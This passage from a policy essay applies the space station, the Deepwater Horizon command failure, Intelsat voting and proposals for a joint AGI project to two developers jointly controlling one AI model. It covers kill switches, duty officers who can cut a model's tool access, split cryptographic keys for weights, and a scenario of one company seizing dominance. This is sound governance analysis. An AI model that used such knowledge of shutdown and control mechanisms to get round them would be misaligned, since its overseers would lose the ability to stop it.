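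Monitoring is the function least worth dividing, because a pattern spread across several firms' records is easy to miss, as happened in the test breaches of 2026. NASA's memorandum with the Russians allows partners to keep their data confidential but requires them to share whatever is necessary for safe operations, and the others may use that data only for safety. A and B could adopt nearly the same wording, which would let a duty officer read both firms' records without giving either firm the other's customer list.

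That duty officer would need the power to disconnect every tool and suspend every customer's access at both firms. One lesson from Nauka is that no tool should connect to the live model until the duty officer has successfully switched that tool off in a test. This is easier with software than with a spacecraft because A and B can build the command link before they attach anything. They could also make each tool's permission expire after a short time unless the duty officer renews it. A faulty tool would then lose its access without anyone intervening, much as Nauka probably stopped firing its thrusters because it ran out of fuel. An ambulance service that used the model would still need dispatchers ready to take over when the permission lapsed.

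A and B would find it harder to copy the political bargain behind the station. The partners are not equals, since NASA chairs the senior board and makes the final decision in an emergency. Russia could accept this partly because it kept its own modules and NASA depended on them; on July 29, Russian thrusters steadied the station. No partner could leave with a complete station, whereas B has its own copy of the weights and can leave with a complete model. A's authority in an emergency therefore lasts only as long as B chooses to respect it.

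## The Deepwater Horizon oil rig: one operator, several owners and two commanders

Oil companies routinely share a well by each owning a percentage of it and appointing one partner, the operator, to run it. They can't each run a separate piece, as the space station's partners do, because a well, like a model's weights, works only as a whole. The best-documented test of this arrangement began on April 20, 2010, when the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven of the 126 people on board died, the rig sank two days later, and about 3.19 million barrels of oil reached the sea before engineers capped the well in July.

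### What the partners sign

The owners' contract is called a joint operating agreement, and industry bodies publish model forms for it. Details vary, but under most agreements the operator hires the contractors, supervises the work and pays the bills, then collects each partner's share of the cost. The operator normally makes no profit from operating the well, only from its share of the oil.

The operator and the non-operating partners sit on an operating committee, which votes on budgets and on major steps such as drilling another well. Voting power is usually proportional to ownership, and the agreement sets the percentage needed to pass a proposal. Under some agreements, the partners approve each large expense in writing instead of meeting. A partner that opposes a new well can often refuse to pay for it and give up some or all of its share of the proceeds, while the others go ahead.

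The operator makes the decisions between votes. Its partners have a right to the well's data and can audit the accounts. They can also remove the operator for reasons listed in the agreement, typically insolvency or a serious breach that it fails to put right. These rights take months to exercise, so they would be useless to a partner who learned one evening that the crew was about to make a mistake.

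If the operator causes a loss through ordinary carelessness, it normally owes its partners nothing, and the operator and its partners bear the loss in proportion to their shares. The usual exceptions are wilful misconduct and gross negligence, which roughly means reckless disregard of an obvious danger. Without this limit on liability, few companies would agree to be operator, since they would be working at cost while also covering their partners' losses.

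The limit resembles the space station's agreement not to sue, but it weakens the incentive for care less. In the earlier example, a station partner would skip a $5 million test worth $10 million to the partners together, because it would pay the whole cost and get a fifth of the benefit. An operator with a 65% share of a well would pay $3.25 million for the same test and gain $6.5 million, so it would want the test done. The operator has this incentive only for losses that fall on the partners. It would count damage to beaches and fishing grounds only if the law made the partners pay for it.

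### BP's well and Transocean's rig

BP owned 65% of Macondo, Anadarko Petroleum 25% and MOEX Offshore 10%, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2015). BP was the operator, and the other two were non-operating partners. Among the three owners, BP was clearly in command. Their agreement gave it "the exclusive right and duty" to conduct operations and made it an independent contractor that its partners could not direct.

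But BP didn't own the rig or employ most of the people on it. Transocean owned Deepwater Horizon and supplied the drilling crew, and Halliburton was the cement contractor. BP kept its own representatives on board, called well site leaders. The notes in gCaptain's *Deepwater Horizon Hearings* record a witness, Captain Smith, admitting that some oil companies' representatives worry about time and become adversaries of the rig's crew. The notes also raise the question of who would make the final decision if the representative and the rig's two senior managers disagreed about a dangerous well.

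On April 20 the crew was preparing to leave the well temporarily. They ran a negative pressure test, which lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether the cement keeps oil and gas out. The first result was unclear, so they ran the test again. Both the Transocean crew and BP's well site leader wrongly concluded that the well had passed. Requiring a second party to agree adds no protection when both parties misread the same evidence in the same way.

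### The master and the installation manager

The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) gives the fullest account of the rig's command structure. Command alternated between two Transocean managers: the offshore installation manager while the rig was connected to a well, and the master, or ship's captain, when it travelled between wells and in any emergency. Under the rig's manual, they could hand over command by word of mouth, noting the time and, where possible, announcing the change over the loudspeakers.

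Deepwater Horizon was hard to classify because it held its position with computer-controlled thrusters instead of anchors. US regulations treat an American rig of this type as a vessel underway even while it drills, so under those rules the master would have been in command throughout. But this rig was registered in the Marshall Islands, whose officials had entered it in the wrong category. They later called this a clerical error, and the Coast Guard concluded that the error had made the dual command possible. Who commanded the rig therefore depended on how it was classified, much as Microsoft's duty to put a model through review depended on what counted as a first release.

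When the well blew out at about 9:50 p.m., the master was on the bridge with visiting executives from BP and Transocean, and the installation manager was in his cabin. After the explosions, the subsea supervisor came to the bridge and said he was activating the emergency disconnect system (EDS), which was meant to seal the well and release the rig from it. The master answered, "No, calm down. We're not EDSing." BP's well site leader first said that the crew had shut the well in, but told the supervisor to "hit the button" when he insisted on disconnecting. The supervisor pressed it, but the system had no hydraulic power and the rig stayed attached to the well.

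The installation manager arrived about five minutes later. The master asked his permission to disconnect, received it, and gave the order to the supervisor, who replied that he had already pressed the button. Under the manual, the master should already have taken over command from the installation manager.

That August a Coast Guard captain asked Paul Johnson, the Transocean manager who supervised the rig from shore, whether he was clear about who had been in charge. "I'm not sure," Johnson replied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010).

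### What the confusion changed

The US Coast Guard says only that the dual command "may have" affected the decision to disconnect. The master did not know he had the authority to use the disconnect system. The Coast Guard couldn't determine whether he hesitated because he was indecisive, because nobody had trained him on the system, or because command had never formally passed to him.

Going by the investigators' timeline, the exchange over permission probably made no difference to the fire, because the supervisor had already pressed the button, apparently against the master's instruction, and it hadn't worked. An earlier attempt might have succeeded while the rig still had power. But the first explosion followed the gas alarms almost immediately, and even a single, well-trained commander might not have acted fast enough.

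A more important gap may have had little to do with the two managers. Gas alarms reached an officer on the bridge who had the controls for shutting down the engines, which could have ignited the gas. When crew in the engine control room phoned her to ask what was going on, she didn't mention the gas or advise a shutdown, because she had no training or procedure that told her to. Investigators thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. But it would also have cut power to the thrusters, and the rig could then have drifted and damaged its connection to the well. Somebody needed to weigh those dangers in advance, because the officer had no time to do it that night.

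### Transocean's reply

Transocean answered in June 2011 with a long brief requesting more than 230 corrections (Clanton, 2011, *Transocean accuses Coast Guard of “overt errors” in spill report*). According to Dittrick (2011), in *Transocean criticizes USCG draft report on Deepwater Horizon*, the company concentrated on four points. It denied that badly maintained equipment had ignited the gas, and said that BP's risky decisions had let out so much gas that ignition was inevitable. It said that its crew had properly maintained the blowout preventer, the large valve assembly on the seabed that should have closed the well. It also said that the engines had not failed to shut down, because on a rig of this type a person decides whether to shut them down. Finally, it said that the general alarm was set to manual to avoid repeated false alarms, which teach a crew to ignore it.

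These are serious arguments, and the one about the engines is persuasive on the design. But it makes the missing procedure look worse, because a system that relies on a person to stop it needs someone who knows when to do so. The four points did not address the command structure, although some of the 230 corrections may have. The company also suggested that the investigators had an agenda, according to Fox News' *Transocean Coast Guard report on oil spill flawed* (2011).

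Transocean could respond so publicly because the Coast Guard released its report in April, before its head, the Commandant, had finished reviewing it. Such reports normally stay private until that review is finished, according to testimony published by the House Committee on Natural Resources. The Commandant's decision came out in September. He agreed with most of the report but rejected its conclusion that the Marshall Islands had failed to ensure that the rig followed the rules, according to Winston & Strawn's *U.S. Coast Guard Issues its Final Action on the Deepwater Horizon* (2011). gCaptain reported that he disagreed with most of the companies' and survivors' comments but ordered a reassessment of the licences and training required on such rigs.

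Dual command was already a concern before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. gCaptain's *Deepwater investigation lessons we failed to learn* quotes the official response to an earlier investigation, which agreed that a drillship's master must have "full unequivocal authority" over safety and evacuation. The article complains that installation managers still outranked captains on Transocean's rigs.

### How far one operator settles command

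None of Macondo's three owners disputed that it had a single operator. The agreement covered relations among the owners, while the confusion arose inside a contractor's crew. Naming an operator therefore settles which partner makes the final decision, but not who gives orders on site when the operator has hired other firms to do the work.

AI developers hire other firms too. If A operates a model for itself and B, a cloud company may own the computers and a testing firm may run the exercises, as Irregular did. An engineer at the testing firm could not tell from A's authority over B whether he can stop a run without asking anyone. For every site where the model runs, the partners could require A to name one person on duty who can stop it, and to put that person's powers into the contractor's agreement as well.

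The rig also shows why changing commanders in an emergency is risky. Somebody has to recognise the emergency, and then two people, possibly in different rooms, have to agree that command has passed. On the space station, by contrast, the flight director is in charge before and after something goes wrong. Two developers who prefer separate managers for routine work and emergencies could make the handover automatic, so that a particular alarm transfers command and notifies everyone. They would also have to practise the handover. Deepwater Horizon's crew held fire drills at the same time every week but had never rehearsed abandoning the rig after a blowout.

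### Dividing the fault

The disaster was a natural example of the problem of many hands because so many firms had contributed to it. In September 2014 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in New Orleans who heard the combined cases, assigned 67% of the fault for the blowout and spill to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton. He found BP grossly negligent and the two contractors negligent. BP also owned 65% of the well, but the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence, since Barbier divided the fault according to each firm's conduct.

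| Company | Role | Share of the well | Share of the fault | Civil penalties for the spill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Operator | 65% | 67% | $5.5 billion, by settlement |
| Anadarko | Non-operating partner | 25% | None | $159.5 million, by court order |
| MOEX | Non-operating partner | 10% | None | $70 million, plus at least $20 million of environmental projects, by settlement |
| Transocean | Owner of the rig | None | 30% | $1 billion, by settlement |
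| Halliburton | Cement contractor | None | 3% | The government did not seek any from it in this case |

The finding of gross negligence against BP raised the maximum penalty from $1,100 to $4,300 for each barrel spilled, which Carrier Management (2015) described as almost quadrupling BP's potential fines. The maximum for 3.19 million barrels was about $13.7 billion, and BP settled for well under half of that. It separately paid more than $1 billion in criminal fines.

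Barbier had cleared Anadarko of negligence in 2011. He held that, because the agreement made BP an independent contractor, whatever information Anadarko had received "did not give rise to a duty to intercede". He later kept evidence of what Anadarko knew out of the trials. A non-operating partner could thus have the right to see the well's data without a duty to act on it.

### What Anadarko paid

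Although Anadarko was not at fault, the Coast Guard billed it for the clean-up jointly with BP, MOEX and Transocean, and each company was liable to the government for the whole amount. Under the operating agreement, BP paid first and then asked its partners for their shares. Anadarko refused, arguing that BP had been grossly negligent, which under the agreement would release Anadarko from contributing.

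The two companies settled in October 2011. Anadarko paid BP $4 billion, and BP agreed to cover any later compensation claims against Anadarko, but not penalties. The spill response alone cost about $14 billion, of which Anadarko's quarter share would have been $3.5 billion, so Anadarko probably paid much less than its share once other damage is counted. It might have done better by waiting for Barbier's 2014 ruling, but it could not have known how he would decide, and the agreement's test for gross negligence may have differed from his.

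The Clean Water Act, the main US law on water pollution, imposes a separate penalty on any "owner, operator, or person in charge" of a facility that spills oil, whether or not that party was at fault. In 2012 Barbier ruled that Anadarko was liable as an owner. An appeals court agreed, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Before Deepwater Horizon, the government had almost never named non-operating owners in oil spill cases, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *BP has settled its Clean Water Act penalty claims* (2015).

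Barbier still had to set the amount. At $1,100 a barrel, the maximum was about $3.5 billion. The government wanted well over $1 billion, and Anadarko wanted a nominal sum. The law lists eight factors for a judge to consider, and Barbier found that the most important here were the seriousness of the spill, which favoured the maximum, and Anadarko's lack of fault, which favoured the minimum.

He weighed them against each other by considering the purposes of the penalty. The main ones are to punish and deter, and there was little reason to punish a company that had done nothing wrong. A large penalty might only have discouraged investment in offshore wells. But the law is also meant to make polluting businesses bear the cost instead of the public, and Anadarko was part of the business that had caused this spill. Barbier added that a substantial penalty might make investors more selective about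 the operators they back. He settled on $50 a barrel, or $159.5 million, which was 4.5% of the maximum. He would have set a lower penalty if someone unconnected to Anadarko had caused the spill.

Anadarko objected that penalties of this kind would harm safety by pushing non-operating partners to interfere in operations. Barbier doubted that this one was large enough to do so. In a public statement reported in Offshore Engineer's *Anadarko hit with US$159.5 million Macondo fine*, the company welcomed the reduction but maintained that penalising a non-operator "for events beyond its control" was inconsistent with the law's intent. This argument has some merit. During the spill Anadarko had no authority to insist on a role in the response, and it contributed only two vessels that helped to fight the fire, some equipment that nobody used, and five people lent to an effort that employed 48,000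 at its peak.

Anadarko also seems to have gained by going to trial. It paid about $6.4 million in penalties for each percentage point of the well that it owned, while MOEX, which settled, paid about $9 million a point, based on the judge's estimate that its settlement was worth about $90 million in penalties.

### The price of staying passive

A passive partner can therefore avoid blame and still have to pay. Anadarko had spent $38.5 million on its share of the drilling, and it later paid BP and the government about 108 times as much. The judge put the costs that BP had avoided at $13.5 million, of which Anadarko's share was about $3.4 million. Most of the $13.5 million came from two cost-saving decisions that contributed to the blowout. The rest was the price of the cement repair that a correct reading of the pressure test would have required.

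The $4 billion was a much stronger warning to investors than the penalty was. It could make them choose operators more carefully, as Barbier hoped, but they make that choice before drilling starts. A partner that later learns of a danger has a strong financial reason to intervene, but an agreement like Macondo's gives it no power to do so. The owner with a 25% share of the losses, for example, could not have ordered a better cement test.

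If A operates a shared model and B only pays, votes and receives reports, B should expect to be in a similar position. B would be sensible to ask for authority to stop the model before it invests. But Anadarko avoided a finding of negligence because it had no control over BP's work. A partner that can stop a model may have to explain why it didn't, and some companies' lawyers will prefer that they not have that power. B would then avoid blame but leave A's mistakes uncorrected, and it could still have to help pay for them.

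## Intelsat and the proposals for a single joint AI project

Like the owners of the Macondo well, the founders of Intelsat, an international consortium for communications satellites, let their largest member run the project. When Intelsat began in 1964, Comsat, an American company, held most of the votes and managed the satellites. The other members accepted this for a few years and then took the management away from Comsat. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very capable AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar. The paper argues that a joint project to build AGI could copy Intelsat's early design.

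### Votes in proportion to use

The US government wanted a global satellite system partly for prestige. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the Americans were ahead in communications satellites and hoped to use them to win over developing countries. The government also expected AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the US, to otherwise build its own system that mainly served rich countries. Congress therefore passed a law in 1962 to create a company called Comsat. Communications carriers and the public each held half of its shares, and the President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

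The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the founding terms. Each member had a quota, which determined how much it paid towards an estimated $200 million, how much of the satellites it owned and how many votes it cast. The negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The US started with 61.0%, Britain with 8.4%, and France and West Germany with 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, which is probably a slip, since the limit on new members' shares could then have pushed the US just below half.)

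Intelsat's members owned the satellites "in undivided shares", so no satellite belonged to a single member. This makes Intelsat a closer match for a model's weights than the space station is.

A committee made up of the larger members and groups of smaller ones ran the consortium. The committee tried to act unanimously and voted if that failed.

| Step | Votes needed | What this meant with the 1964 quotas |
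|---|---|---|
| Holding a meeting | 8.5 more than the largest member's vote | The US had to attend, along with members holding 8.5 votes |
| Ordinary decision | A majority of the votes cast | The US could win alone |
| Fourteen important matters | 12.5 more than the largest member's vote | The US needed 12.5 votes from others |
| Some of those matters, after 60 days without a decision | 8.5 more than the largest member's vote | The US needed 8.5 votes from others |

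The US had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. Together the three had 8.5 votes, exactly what the US needed from other members after 60 days. With their support, it could then go ahead with a budget, a contract or a launch even if every European member objected. Until then, it also needed at least four European votes. Britain's 8.4 votes would not have been enough on their own, even after 60 days.

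No important decision could pass without the US, because it needed 73.5 votes and the other members had 39 altogether. New members would reduce the existing members' quotas, but the agreement limited the new members' combined share to 17%, so the US quota could not fall below 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83).

Most decisions were unanimous, according to Forethought. The thresholds may still have mattered, because members who can predict the outcome of a vote have a reason to settle beforehand. But it is hard to tell from this record how well the rules would have handled a serious dispute.

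### The owner that also managed

As manager, Comsat prepared the budgets, recommended which type of satellite to build, chose the contractors and operated the system. It then voted on its own budgets and recommendations, holding 61% of the votes. A later US Senate report points out that Comsat was also a publicly traded company with shareholders to satisfy, while its partners were initially government post and telephone agencies.

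The other members had some protection. Comsat needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000. Those approvals and Comsat's fee as manager were among the fourteen matters on which it needed votes from others. Comsat had to give every representative the information needed for the job, and the committee could bring in technicians nominated by members to help assess designs. If A operates a shared model and B does not, B could ask for these same protections, starting with a say over what A charges for operating it. Members also agreed not to hold each other liable for a failed satellite, much as the space station's partners did later.

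These safeguards did not satisfy the members for long. The interim agreement required talks on a permanent one, and *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a set of American position papers that Doyle, Miller and colleagues (1968) drafted for those talks, records other members' proposals. Several wanted an international secretariat as manager. The French suggested keeping Comsat for technical work and giving policy and finance to a secretariat. A group of European countries demanded that neither one country nor the two or three largest together be able to "prevent or impose a decision" by the weight of their votes.

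An American participant later told the COMSAT History Project that the members, by then about 69 of them, wanted an international organisation "rather than a U.S. dominated one". He thought this was one reason the talks took so long.

The dispute also had a legal side. Comsat signed contracts on behalf of the members, including leases for satellite control facilities in Italy and Australia. According to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969), the consortium could have continued this way, but a separate legal entity could sign contracts for itself and carry the obligations in place of its members, which would make it much clearer whom to sue.

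The American papers acknowledge that a permanent US veto was "not obtainable" and discuss what to ask for in return for giving it up, such as a promise that Comsat would remain manager for some years. They also consider a rule that no two members could block a decision. The drafters thought this would reduce US influence very little, because the US could almost always find two or more allies on an important matter.

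### The settlement of 1973

The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973, four years after the talks began. It capped the US vote at 40%, however much the country used the system. Substantive decisions by the new board of governors needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their votes. The three largest members could therefore neither force a decision through alone nor block one that everybody else wanted, which is what the Europeans had asked for. Comsat stayed on as manager during a transition, and by 1979 Intelsat's own executive, under a director general, had taken over.

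The US accepted this partly because it had already made the decisions it cared about most. It had wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations. By 1969, Intelsat's satellites covered the whole world. Forethought describes this as trading long-term influence for speed and early control. Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, so the Europeans had good reason to wait for a better deal.

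An AI developer that expects its lead to grow would be less willing to make that trade. An interim agreement could also be dangerous for the weaker partner in an AI project. Intelsat's members could take the management away from Comsat because they owned the satellites jointly and Comsat had no set of its own. If A runs the shared model under interim terms and keeps a copy of the weights, A will still have the model even if B negotiates it out of the job. The partners can postpone many questions, but they should decide before training ends who will hold the weights.

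### Weighted votes need a third partner

Suppose that A owns 61% of a model and B owns 39%. Any threshold up to 61% lets A decide alone, and any higher threshold requires both to agree. Weighted voting between two partners therefore gives either one partner sole control or each partner a veto, whatever percentages they choose.

A third partner makes deadlock less likely. If A has 55% of the votes, B has 30% and C has 15%, a two-thirds rule lets A go ahead with the support of either B or C. B and C still have some influence because they can block A together, though they can't pass anything without A.

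C could be a government, a cloud company or a foundation. But A would prefer a C that depends on A's business, so B would be foolish to let A choose C.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) turns the Intelsat model into a concrete design. He describes it as work in progress, says he doesn't currently plan to pursue this line of research, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The design is still useful because it is specific enough to check.

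The project would have nine founding members: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the project's rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would receive profits but no votes. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project.

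The project would own the models and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop them. The US could decide ordinary matters with its voting majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block them. These decisions include choosing the contractor, limiting what behaviour the developers may train into a model, deploying it and releasing its weights.

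The draft treaty at the end of the paper, however, requires only two-thirds of the votes and leaves out the founders' consent. Shares that companies buy carry no votes, so if companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 ÷ 77 = 67.5% of the votes and could make every major decision alone. A cap on the largest vote, like the one Intelsat adopted in 1973, would prevent this.

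MacAskill also proposes physical checks, mainly to prevent the US from seizing the project once it has built AGI. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres.

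These checks depend on the number of countries that agree, while board votes are weighted by share, so the two can conflict. Six of the smaller founders could unlock the weights without the US, even though the US could veto a board decision to do so. The kill switches could also stop the project needlessly. If each of the nine leaders could stop the whole project alone, and each independently raised a false alarm in 5% of reviews, at least one of them would stop it needlessly in 37% of reviews (1 − 0.95⁹). MacAskill doesn't specify how much one switch would stop or who could order a restart.

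He also doesn't say who would supervise the running model from hour to hour. A board of governments couldn't, so daily command would probably fall to the contractor. That company would be in much the same position as Comsat, but without the votes. It would know the system better than anyone on the board, so the board would need its own engineers to question what the contractor told it.

The treaty would be interim, like Intelsat's first agreement. Definitive terms would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, whether AGI had arrived. Microsoft and OpenAI spent years on that question before dropping it from their announced terms. The 2045 deadline means that members would have to renegotiate even if they never agreed on the answer, but a member with a grievance could face a long wait.

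### An allied partnership and a CERN for AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments that would train frontier models at facilities with extensive security controls. The partners would begin with a pilot project, increase their investment based on the results, and only then bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come last.

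The incentive to join is access to advanced chips, since a related agreement would stop countries without certified AI regulation from importing them. This incentive depends on chips remaining scarce and training remaining expensive. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many sites, would weaken the case.

His gradual approach suits two developers better than MacAskill's treaty does, because a pilot lets them learn whether they can work together while each still has its own models. Until they fold those models into the joint project, either can leave over a bad decision. Folding them in is risky because a developer without its own model or a copy of the shared one has very little to bargain with.

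Other people have suggested a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's rules are very different from Intelsat's. Each member state has one vote on its council, whatever it pays, and the council appoints a director-general to run the laboratory. An AI laboratory with the same rules would have one person clearly in charge, and no member could gain control by paying more.

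| | Intelsat from 1964 | MacAskill's design | An AI laboratory with CERN's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the system | The members, in undivided shares | The project, with members as shareholders | The laboratory |
| Who holds it | Comsat operates the satellites | Founders hold parts of the encrypted weights | The laboratory |
| Who commands daily operations | Comsat | Probably the contracted company | The director-general |
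| What breaks a deadlock | A lower threshold after 60 days, for some matters | The US majority on ordinary matters only | A vote of the member states |

The US seems unlikely to accept one vote among many in a project that would need its companies, chips and money. It avoided negotiating Intelsat through the United Nations in the 1960s partly because developing countries were likely to demand one vote each. CERN also publishes its results, whereas an AI laboratory would have to keep its most important result, the model weights, secret. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer Intelsat as a template because they expect AGI's main uses to be commercial, and Intelsat was a business as well as a diplomatic project.

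### Two older proposals

OpenAI's 2018 charter committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether a rival met these conditions, and it left the terms of its help to later agreements. The charter therefore did not establish who would run the combined project or what say OpenAI would have in it.

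There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on the promise. The promise would have been hard to enforce, because OpenAI could always argue that a rival was not close enough to AGI or not careful enough. Keeping it would also have required OpenAI to stop competing when winning would be worth most to its investors.

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a multinational consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. No government has set it up. MacAskill's design keeps the monopoly but relies more on inducements. It would offer countries outside the project a share of its profits and access to its models if they don't train frontier models.

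### Altman's three options

The idea of merging the laboratories came up again in October 2026, when Sam Altman described three possible futures to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* (October 19). Huxiu's fuller summary, *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), says that the account relied on two people with knowledge of the meeting and that the remarks were not a formal strategy document. Other outlets have repeated the story, but they all draw on the same report and so don't confirm it independently.

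Altman reportedly favoured the first option, an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Developers would keep their own models but submit them to inspection. He had proposed something similar in 2023 with his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

He called the second option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The main laboratories would merge, or do their frontier research through one institution that supplied models to the participating countries. This is the only one of the three options that would involve joint control of a model. Huxiu points out that the plan leaves open who would lead the institution, and that the struggle for power would continue inside it.

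In the third option, which Altman called the "Eliezer plan", one company builds AI that can improve itself and becomes rich enough to deny its rivals the chips they need, or to "melt everyone else's GPUs". The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." The label is a little unfair to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In 2022 he used burning all GPUs as an example of how drastic an action would have to be to stop others from building dangerous AI, and said he was not advocating it.

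The second label could also mislead. Hassabis had suggested a CERN-like institution years earlier, but in July 2026 he proposed a standards body. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and formal requirements might follow. The companies would remain separate competitors. Infobae describes the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI as a reduced version of the Demis plan, but setting standards for several companies' models would not give those companies joint control of a single model.

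Altman said that OpenAI would decide within a year which option to promote, and that it must not lose ground to competitors in the meantime. On October 22, The Information reported on an internal effort called "pacing 2.0". According to Jagran Josh's *Why Sam Altman Rejects GPU Monopoly for Safe AI Development*, the effort would set limits on AI systems that can continuously improve themselves. Three days earlier, Anthropic had said that it would propose a policy framework for the pace of AI research by January 15, 2027, or explain why it had not. Neither step commits the companies to sharing a model.

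### Would a joint project reduce racing?

The main argument for a joint project is that competitors cut corners for fear of falling behind. In a hypothetical example, two developers each have a new model and could spend three more months testing it. The tests would save each developer $1 billion in expected accident costs, but a developer that waited alone would lose $4 billion in sales to the other, so neither waits. If both waited, neither would lose sales to the other, and each would be $1 billion better off. A single owner of both models would therefore run the tests.

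Altman's first option, a binding agreement to wait, is attractive because it would achieve the same result without a merger. But the two developers would have to trust an inspector to catch cheating, whereas partners in a joint project would have no separate models to cheat with. A joint project would still need to stop outsiders. MacAskill would require members to get approval for any training run above 10²⁷ operations, and would invite China to join, but not as a founder. If China declined and built its own system, the race would continue between fewer, larger competitors.

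MacAskill's design would also speed up AI at first. He wants the project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, so that it gets far enough ahead to slow down later. He says he would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over its development. The plan works only if the members slow down once they are ahead, and a project that had spent a trillion dollars on a model would face considerable pressure to earn the money back.

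### Concentrated power and lost checks

A joint project replaces several powerful organisations with one. MacAskill names this among his main hesitations about the idea, alongside bureaucracy and worse decision-making. He replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single country, because each member fears domination by the others and will insist on safeguards.

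Whether this reply succeeds depends on the alternative to the joint project. Even a minority vote and a share of the weights would give other countries some protection that they would lack if the American government ran a project nobody else could inspect. But the joint project would concentrate power more than several companies under effective regulation would, and its members' safeguards would have to make up for the competitors it removes. Altman said in July that it would be terrible for one company, one person or one model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, according to Infobae. A merged laboratory with the only frontier model could also have that much power.

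Competitors also check one another without meaning to. Anthropic looked for breaches in its own tests in July 2026 because OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In a merged laboratory, the same managers might have overlooked both problems, and no competitor's announcement would have prompted them to look again. The project could preserve some of this checking by hiring two companies to test each other's work. But if both relied on the same board for their contracts, each might hesitate to report problems that would embarrass the board.

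### One larger target

A joint project's effect on theft is less clear. Forethought lists better security as an advantage of a joint project over private companies, because governments would be more involved. But it warns that having more participants could make security harder than in a purely American project. In 2024 Belfield wrote that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders.

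When several companies have similar models, a thief needs to steal from only the least secure one. If four companies each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 34%. Theft would still be less likely with a single joint project, even if its chance were 20%, twice that of any one company.

But the stolen model might be much more capable than anything else in the world, because the project had put everyone's resources into it. At these odds, the joint project is worse on this count if a theft from it would do more than about 1.7 times (34 ÷ 20) as much damage as the thefts it prevented. A theft could easily exceed that if the project is as far ahead as MacAskill wants it to be. The members would then have to protect the weights from one another as well as from outsiders, since the government hosting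 the most data centres would have the best opportunity to take them.

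## Splitting the keys to a model with cryptography

In MacAskill's design, six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could unlock the encrypted weights. Suitable cryptography can likewise stop one developer from running a shared model without the other's consent, whereas a contract can only forbid it and let the other developer sue afterwards.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call joint control over running a program "shareable execution control". In their example, the Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take with a new AI technology. Alpha offers Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology in exchange for the same control over Beta's use. The simplest version is a program that starts only after several people have entered their passwords.

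They leave open whether a shutdown should need everyone's consent or only one party's. They worry that partners might shut a system down so often that it becomes useless, and that a malicious party might threaten to shut down something society depends on. One of their remedies for abuse is to make the shutdown power revocable, but it is unclear who would revoke it when there are only two partners.

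### One secret in three pieces

For B, encrypting the weights and then dividing the key is safer than relying on passwords alone. If the model sits on A's computers, A's engineers can delete the code that checks B's password, but encrypted weights are useless without the key. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the standard method for dividing a key in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 7, and A, B and an escrow company, C, each hold a share of it. Any two of them should be able to recover the key, but nobody should be able to do so alone. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random multiplier, in this case 3, and calculates f(x) = 7 + 3x for x = 1, 2 and 3. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so each result is replaced by its remainder after dividing by 11.

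| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 16 | 5 |

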